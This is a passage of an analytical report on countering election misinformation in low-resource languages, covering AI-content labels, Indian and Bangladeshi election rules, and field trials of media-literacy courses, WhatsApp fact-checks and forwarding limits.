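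YouTube and TikTok did far better in Indicator's test than in Dismislab's. Differences between the tests are a simpler explanation than neglect of Bengali. Indicator's files came from three large companies' generators, whereas Bangladeshi campaigners probably joined short clips together in an editing program, which can remove the metadata. Abrar and Islam noticed cuts every eight seconds in two of the videos. Indicator's test also took place two months later, and most platforms had improved since its first audit in October. To measure any neglect of Bengali, someone would have to upload the same files with Bengali and English speech.

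### What labels do to belief

A label describes how an item was made, but viewers may wrongly treat it as a sign of whether the item is true. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which a representative sample of British adults saw a text and half were told that AI had generated it. The label made the text seem less accurate but had few wider effects. A label can therefore weaken trust in an accurate AI-written explainer as well as in a false one.

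*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews experiments that compared labels describing an item's origin with labels warning that it might mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but origin labels alone hardly changed whether people intended to engage with a post, and warnings did more to discourage sharing. This puts small languages at a disadvantage, because warnings require somebody who understands the claim, whereas software can apply origin labels without understanding the content.

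Labelling some items may also make people trust unlabelled ones more. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes this "implied truth effect" for credibility warnings and notes that it persisted even after researchers explained the labelling policy to participants. AI labels seem to have a similar effect. In one experiment described in *Unspectacular Feed*, they made participants less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images, but more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. Participants also became more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) points out that at least one earlier study tested only misleading AI images, so it could not have found the last two effects.

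A small increase in trust could cancel out the benefit where most falsehoods are made without AI. Suppose a share *a* of falsehoods is AI-made and platforms label a share *l* of those. A label lowers belief by *d* percentage points, and unlabelled falsehoods gain *u* points. If all falsehoods have the same audience, labelling reduces average belief in them only when:

*u* < *d* × *al* / (1 − *al*)

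About 12% of Bangladesh's debunked election falsehoods were AI-made, and Facebook labelled 40% of the AI videos in Dismislab's sample. If a label lowered belief in a falsehood by 20 points, a figure invented for illustration, a one-point rise in belief in the unlabelled falsehoods would cancel the gain at that labelling rate. If every AI-made falsehood were labelled, a 2.7-point rise would cancel it. Nobody seems to have measured either effect in Bengali, but labelling only AI content could easily do more harm than good in a country where forged news cards are common.

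Honest people also have a reason to avoid labels. *Unspectacular Feed* cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less, whether or not disclosure was compulsory. A party that labels its videos may therefore be at a disadvantage to one that doesn't, unless someone enforces the rule.

### Rules in India and Bangladesh

India amended its information technology rules in February 2026. Platforms must label AI-generated content, ask users to declare it, and use technical tools to check those declarations. The rules also call for provenance marks but do not prescribe a standard such as C2PA. The amendments cut the time a platform has to obey an official removal order from 36 hours to three. For a post whose views halve every 12 hours, that would reduce the share of views before removal from 88% to 16%, if the order came as soon as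 the post appeared. But someone has to notice the post first, and three hours leaves a platform little time to find a person who understands a small language, so a cautious platform might remove whatever officials ask it to.

For the state election in Bihar, India's Election Commission also required parties to label AI-generated or altered material in their political advertising. The label had to cover at least 10% of the picture, according to Abrar and Islam. The method is crude, and anonymous forgers will ignore the rule. But unlike metadata, the label is part of the image, so it stays visible in Facebook Lite, in a screenshot and in a forwarded WhatsApp message unless someone crops it out. Readers have to understand the label, but translating two words takes little work.

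Bangladesh's 2025 code of conduct, which applied to the 2026 election, did not require AI labels. Clause 16(b) banned the use of AI "with dishonest intent" in any election matter. Clause 16(g) barred parties, candidates and people acting for candidates from making or sharing, with or without AI, false, misleading, biased, hateful or indecent content to mislead voters or damage someone's reputation. Global Voices reports that candidates also had to register their official social media accounts in advance.

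There is little public evidence that anyone enforced these clauses against AI videos. The chief election commissioner warned about AI in December, and the commission expressed concern again on 20 January, but Prothom Alo described the authorities in a headline as "yet to act". Registering candidates' accounts does not address pages that claim no connection with a candidate. The administrator whom Dismislab interviewed wanted an Islamic party in power, but Dismislab did not report that this person worked for one, so it is unclear whether clause 16(g) applied.

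The wording also gives officials wide discretion, because almost all campaign material is biased and most criticism damages somebody's reputation. A commission official told Dismislab that "dishonest intent" mainly meant spreading false information, and that criticism was acceptable if it contained no false claims. But that interpretation is not written into the clause, and another official could read the clause differently. A government could use such a clause against a satirist whose obviously artificial video deceived nobody, while anonymous pages kept operating.

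Jyotirmoy Barua, a Supreme Court lawyer, told Dismislab that the law was not clear enough and that the commission should have required disclaimers on AI content. Such a rule would have been hard to enforce against anonymous pages. But officials would only have had to establish whether a video was AI-made and labeled, which would have left less room to punish critics than a rule that requires judging someone's intent.

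## Field experiments on lessons, corrections and limits on sharing

Private WhatsApp chats seem to have no AI labels, so people have to judge most messages for themselves. Researchers have tested classes, corrections sent by WhatsApp, and payments for opening fewer images and videos. Sustained teaching and regular corrections made people better at judging new claims, while getting people to see less content had much less effect on their beliefs.

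### Two courses in Bihar

*Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2020) tested an hour-long lesson in Gaya, a city in Bihar, India, during the 2019 national election. Fieldworkers visited people at home, showed them how to trace a photograph with a reverse image search, and introduced them to the fact-checking site Alt News. They also corrected four false political stories and left a flyer with tips. Two weeks later, people who had received the lesson were on average no better at recognising false stories than people who had heard a talk about plastic pollution.

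A longer course in the same state worked much better. In *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025), Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues worked with a state agency to teach teenagers in community libraries. The table gives effects in standard deviations (SD).

| | One-hour lesson | Classroom course |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,224 adults with their own phone, internet access and WhatsApp | 13,592 pupils in 583 villages, few of whom had a phone |
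| Teaching | One home visit | Four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks, with homework |
| Examples | Party politics, during an election | Health |
| Comparison group | Talk on plastic pollution | Classes in spoken English |
| Language | Hindi | 43% of homes spoke Hindi, 30% Bhojpuri and 9% Magahi |
| First result | No significant average effect | 0.32 SD better at telling true claims from false ones |
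| Later result | None measured | 0.26 SD after about four months |

Only two of the eight health claims in the first survey after the course had come up in class, so the pupils weren't just remembering answers. Four months later, the researchers telephoned about 2,000 of the pupils and found they were also better at judging political stories from the 2024 election, by 0.31 SD, although the course had avoided politics. Their parents and guardians had improved on health claims by 0.27 SD, perhaps because the children brought home summaries and homework.

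Participants in the one-hour trial had less room to improve than the pupils in the course trial. They already recognised 9.9 of the 12 false stories on average, whereas 55% of the pupils in the course's comparison group believed that exorcism could cure snake bites. The course trial's larger sample doesn't explain the difference in results. Judging by its group sizes, the one-hour trial had about an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.17 SD, roughly half the course's effect.

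People's politics probably also affected how well the lessons worked. Badrinathan's lesson led people who did not support the BJP to recognise slightly more pro-BJP falsehoods, by 0.28 stories, and BJP supporters to recognise 0.14 fewer. Amar and colleagues found no consistent difference by party, but they had to estimate each household's party from its caste and what local leaders said about voting. Teaching scepticism with health examples may avoid making people feel that the teacher is attacking their side.

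The researchers can't say which part of the course worked, because it combined repetition, discussion with classmates, a government certificate and specially recruited teachers, some of them journalists and fact-checkers. A different firm recruited the English teachers for the comparison group, so part of the gain may be due to better teaching. The course changed private judgement more than public behaviour. Pupils said they would share fewer falsehoods but remained reluctant to correct a friend, and only boys became more willing to take part in efforts against misinformation.

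This is still the most encouraging of the trials for low-resource languages, because teachers need no AI model to discuss a rumour in Bhojpuri or Magahi, which have far less digital text than Hindi. The researchers did not compare results by home language, so it is unclear whether children from Bhojpuri-speaking homes learned as much as the others.

The course cost about $4.84 per pupil, or under $1 if existing schoolteachers taught it and start-up costs were excluded. At the higher price, teaching 5,000 pupils in a small language would cost about $24,000. Translation and spreading the start-up costs over fewer pupils would raise that figure, but the total could still be far below the $400,000 a year assumed in the cost model for covering a language.

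Stanford Social Innovation Review reports concerns that adults are harder to reach and that governments may not want to teach scepticism if their own politicians benefit from falsehoods. It also reports plans for a follow-on study that will compare two teaching methods in Brazilian public schools.

### Corrections sent by WhatsApp

A message can answer a rumour that starts two days before a vote, when there is no time for a 14-week course. In *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp*, Bowles, Larreguy and Liu (2020) tested corrections about Covid-19 in Zimbabwe. A trusted civil society organisation sent them to 27,000 subscribers to its WhatsApp newsletter, and the researchers randomised when each person received them. In a survey of 864 people, the messages increased knowledge about the disease by 0.26 standard deviations.

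Bowles and colleagues also estimated that the messages reduced the share of people breaking lockdown rules by 30 percentage points. They used a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list apply to them but not which ones. Only some lists include the sensitive statement, and the difference in the average count estimates the share of people it applies to. The method encourages honesty but gives imprecise results. If the 864 people were split into four equal groups and their counts had a standard deviation of one statement, the margin of error would be about 27 points. The messages probably changed behaviour, but perhaps by much less than 30 points.

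Bowles, Croke and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks*, followed people in South Africa for longer. The fact-checking organisation Africa Check sent participants three fact-checks by WhatsApp every two weeks for six months. Some received a single sentence about each claim, with a link. Others received a four- to eight-minute podcast, one version of which expressed sympathy for people who had been fooled by falsehoods. A control group received none. The final survey was completed by 4,543 people.

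People with an incentive to follow the fact-checks became better at telling true stories from false ones, including stories Africa Check had not covered. The researchers call the effects moderate. Participants did not check claims more often and consumed about as much news as before, so they seem to have become more careful readers. According to EGAP's *Mercury Project Spotlight*, an interview with the researchers, the single sentences and the sympathetic podcast worked best.

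About 83% of the people who received fact-checks could earn more money by correctly answering monthly quizzes about them, and people without that incentive engaged with the fact-checks much less. A tipline with a small budget can't pay its readers, but someone who has just asked it whether the polling stations have moved already has a good reason to read the answer. Neither the Zimbabwean nor the South African trial tested a tipline or an AI chatbot.

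The South African participants also had to understand English. Their average age was 28, about three-quarters lived in towns or cities, and the researchers recruited them through Facebook advertisements. This may matter a lot, because Amar and colleagues note that brief tips helped urban Indians who used the internet and spoke English, but had no effect when fieldworkers delivered them face to face to people offline.

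Single sentences worked, which helps small organisations because one sentence is cheap to translate. Speakers of a language that few people read would need it as a voice note. The podcasts are a poor guide to how well that would work, because they lasted several minutes and a spoken sentence might last ten seconds.

### Opening fewer images and videos

Another approach is to reduce how many falsehoods people see. Before Brazil's 2022 election, researchers paid WhatsApp users to turn off automatic downloads and avoid opening images, videos and audio. The experiment ran from three weeks before the vote to three days after it. Participants then looked at four true and four false headlines and said whether they had seen each one before and whether they thought it was true.

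*Does Reducing Exposure to Image and Video Content on Messaging Apps Reduce the Impact of Misinformation?*, a paper from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that reducing this exposure cut recall of the false stories by 0.38 standard deviations and recall of the true ones by less. Except among heavy users, it did not change belief in the false stories or political polarisation.

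*Deactivation Experiments* (Ventura and Tucker, 2025) describes a larger trial, with a final sample of 2,220 people, around the 2024 elections in India, South Africa and Brazil. For four weeks, some participants avoided media on WhatsApp and others tried to use the app for no more than five minutes a day. The control group changed its behaviour for only three days. Those who used WhatsApp less saw fewer false stories but also less true news, and they were no better at judging which stories were true. Their political attitudes barely changed, although they reported feeling happier and less anxious.

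These results support Simon and Altay's argument that most political falsehoods change few minds. People probably judge a story about a politician partly by what they already think of him, whether or not they have seen the story before. But these trials, like the persuasion experiments, surveyed people about headlines and political attitudes, so they would not detect the benefit of stopping a rumour about polling stations from reaching voters.

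Avoiding media requires no software that understands the language, but people in some places would lose far more by doing it than people elsewhere. In Mali, where voice messages apparently make up most WhatsApp conversations, someone who stopped playing audio would miss most of what friends and relatives said, including any corrections. The participants in these trials were also paid volunteers, and few people would make the same change without pay.

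### How a forwarding limit works

A limit on forwarding affects everyone without paying anyone. Suppose each recipient passes a message to *k* other people on average, and nobody receives it twice. After *n* rounds, the number of people it has reached is:

*k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ

| Average number of people each recipient passes it to (*k*) | People reached after 5 rounds | People reached after 10 rounds |
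|---|---|---|
| 3 | 363 | 88,572 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 170 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

When *k* is below 1, the message dies out. At 0.8, it reaches only four people on average, however long it circulates.

A forwarding limit reduces *k*, the average number of new groups each group passes a rumour to, by restricting how many chats someone can forward a message to at once. Since 2022, WhatsApp users have been able to forward an already forwarded message to only one group at a time, instead of five. For example, if 40 people read a rumour in a group and 1% of them forward it to five similar groups, *k* is 40 × 0.01 × 5, or 2. With a limit of one group, *k* falls to 0.4 and the rumour dies out.

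If the rumour is more alarming and 5% of readers forward it, the limit reduces *k* from 10 to 2. The rumour keeps spreading, but much more slowly, which gives a fact-checker time to answer it. In a language with no fact-checker, the delay helps mainly if people vote before the rumour reaches them.

People can also get round the limit by forwarding the message to one group after another or copying it into a new message. Engadget's *Mozilla urges WhatsApp to combat misinformation ahead of global elections* reports that WhatsApp's broadcast and Communities features also weaken the limit, because they can send a message to hundreds of people at once. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, wanted WhatsApp to restrict these features around elections and to ask users to pause before forwarding anything.

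*How do Indians navigate WhatsApp misinformation?* (Vaid, 2025) quotes a WhatsApp spokesperson as saying that the company's forwarding limits had reduced the spread of "highly forwarded messages" by over 70%. Nobody outside the company can check this figure, because only WhatsApp can count forwards across its whole network. The quoted statement gives no dates, countries or method. If people responded to the limits by copying messages instead of forwarding them, the number of highly forwarded messages would fall even if the same rumours reached as many people.

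A fall of 70% could also result from a fairly small change in behaviour. A message counts as highly forwarded only after five steps. In the simple model, the number of copies at the fifth step is *k*⁵, so reducing *k* by 21% cuts that number by about 70%, but cuts the number at the first step by only 21%. The limits may therefore curb a rumour that stays within a few villages much less than one that crosses the country.

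The 70% figure covers true messages as well as false ones. In the data donated from Jharkhand, 26% of viral messages were misinformation. A sharing limit there would slow about three other messages for every false one, and some of those other messages might be genuine warnings.

### What group administrators can do

A group's administrator can act on a particular message, which a general limit on sharing cannot do. Meta's *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil* explains that administrators can also decide who may post. An administrator could stop everyone else from posting in the last two days before a vote. That would keep out a false recording about polling stations, but it would also stop a neighbour who had rung the election office from telling the group that the recording was false.

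*Creating Group Rules with AI* (Nayak, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which administrators of work and study groups tended to enforce rules, while those of public groups and close-knit groups usually avoided it. In families, the person spreading falsehoods may be an older relative whom nobody wants to confront. Vaid interviewed a 19-year-old from Mumbai whose relatives had removed him from the family chat for pointing out disinformation.

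Nayak and colleagues explored whether AI could make the job easier. They interviewed 20 Indian administrators in Hindi or English for about an hour each. The administrators first used Meta AI, the chatbot built into WhatsApp, to draft rules for their groups. They then looked at mock-ups of hypothetical features, such as an assistant that would read a group's messages, point out possible problems and suggest new rules.

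Administrators of large, formal groups liked the idea of help with rules they might have overlooked. Those who ran small groups of friends or relatives saw little use for it, and some thought written rules would damage relationships. Administrators also worried about privacy and wanted to make the final decisions themselves. No group adopted the imagined features, so the study can't show whether they would reduce the spread of falsehoods.

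The 20 administrators were between 20 and 40 years old, and all had attended college or were still enrolled. Their views may not be typical of someone who runs a Khumi-language village group. That person could write a simple rule without AI, such as requiring anyone who posts voting information to say who confirmed it. An assistant that monitored the group would need to understand Khumi and have the members' permission to read their messages.

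### Doubting true messages

Teaching people to doubt false messages may also make them more sceptical of true ones. After the Bihar course, pupils believed true health claims slightly less than the comparison group. Four months later, Amar and colleagues found no significant difference on true claims about health or politics. Trust in reliable sources was 0.07 SD lower, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.08) but is not reassuring. In South Africa, the fact-checks had no systematic effect on belief in true stories.

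Amar and colleagues consider a little extra scepticism a reasonable price in India, where people tend to believe almost everything and well-known news channels have broadcast false war footage. That seems fair for the pupils in their study. But their surveys used equal numbers of true and false claims, and most messages people receive are probably true. Let *q* be the share of claims that are false, and suppose a lesson reduces belief in false claims by *f* percentage points and belief in true ones by *t* points. People make fewer mistakes overall only when:

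*qf* > (1 − *q*)*t*

If half the claims are false and *f* is 10 points, the lesson reduces mistakes as long as *t* is below 10 points. If only 5% are false, *t* has to be below about half a point. A lesson that looks successful in a survey could therefore lead people to make more mistakes in ordinary life.

Believing a false cure for snake bites works can kill someone, while doubting a true story about a film star does no harm. With voting information, believing a false claim and doubting a true one can both be harmful. If the election commission moves a polling station, a voter who ignores the genuine notice will go to the wrong building, just like someone who believes a false one. It therefore seems better to teach people how to confirm a claim than just to make them suspicious, but in a language with no fact-checker they also need somewhere to ask.

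### Which results should apply to AI-made falsehoods

Judging by their published descriptions, none of these trials measured belief in AI-made falsehoods separately. They mostly tested ordinary rumours, such as the claim that cow urine cures Covid-19. This is a serious gap, though it would be larger if most of what people received were AI-made.

Forwarding limits should work equally well on AI-made messages, because the app counts forwards without examining the content. Corrections should mostly work on them too, since a fact-checker who has called the election office can refute a false claim made in a cloned voice as easily as one made by a real person. Persuading people that a convincing video of a candidate is fake may be harder than correcting a written rumour, and these trials don't show how much harder.

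Media-literacy lessons are likely to carry over only partly to AI-generated misinformation. Asking who made a claim, and whether they would know, is useful whether or not AI produced it. But Badrinathan's lesson taught reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture, and a newly generated picture has none. The Bihar course taught pupils to rely on community health workers for health information. That is usually good advice, but it could mislead someone who receives a voice note in a cloned copy of their local health worker's voice. A future course could teach people to call the supposed speaker to check, which requires no detector and works in any language.
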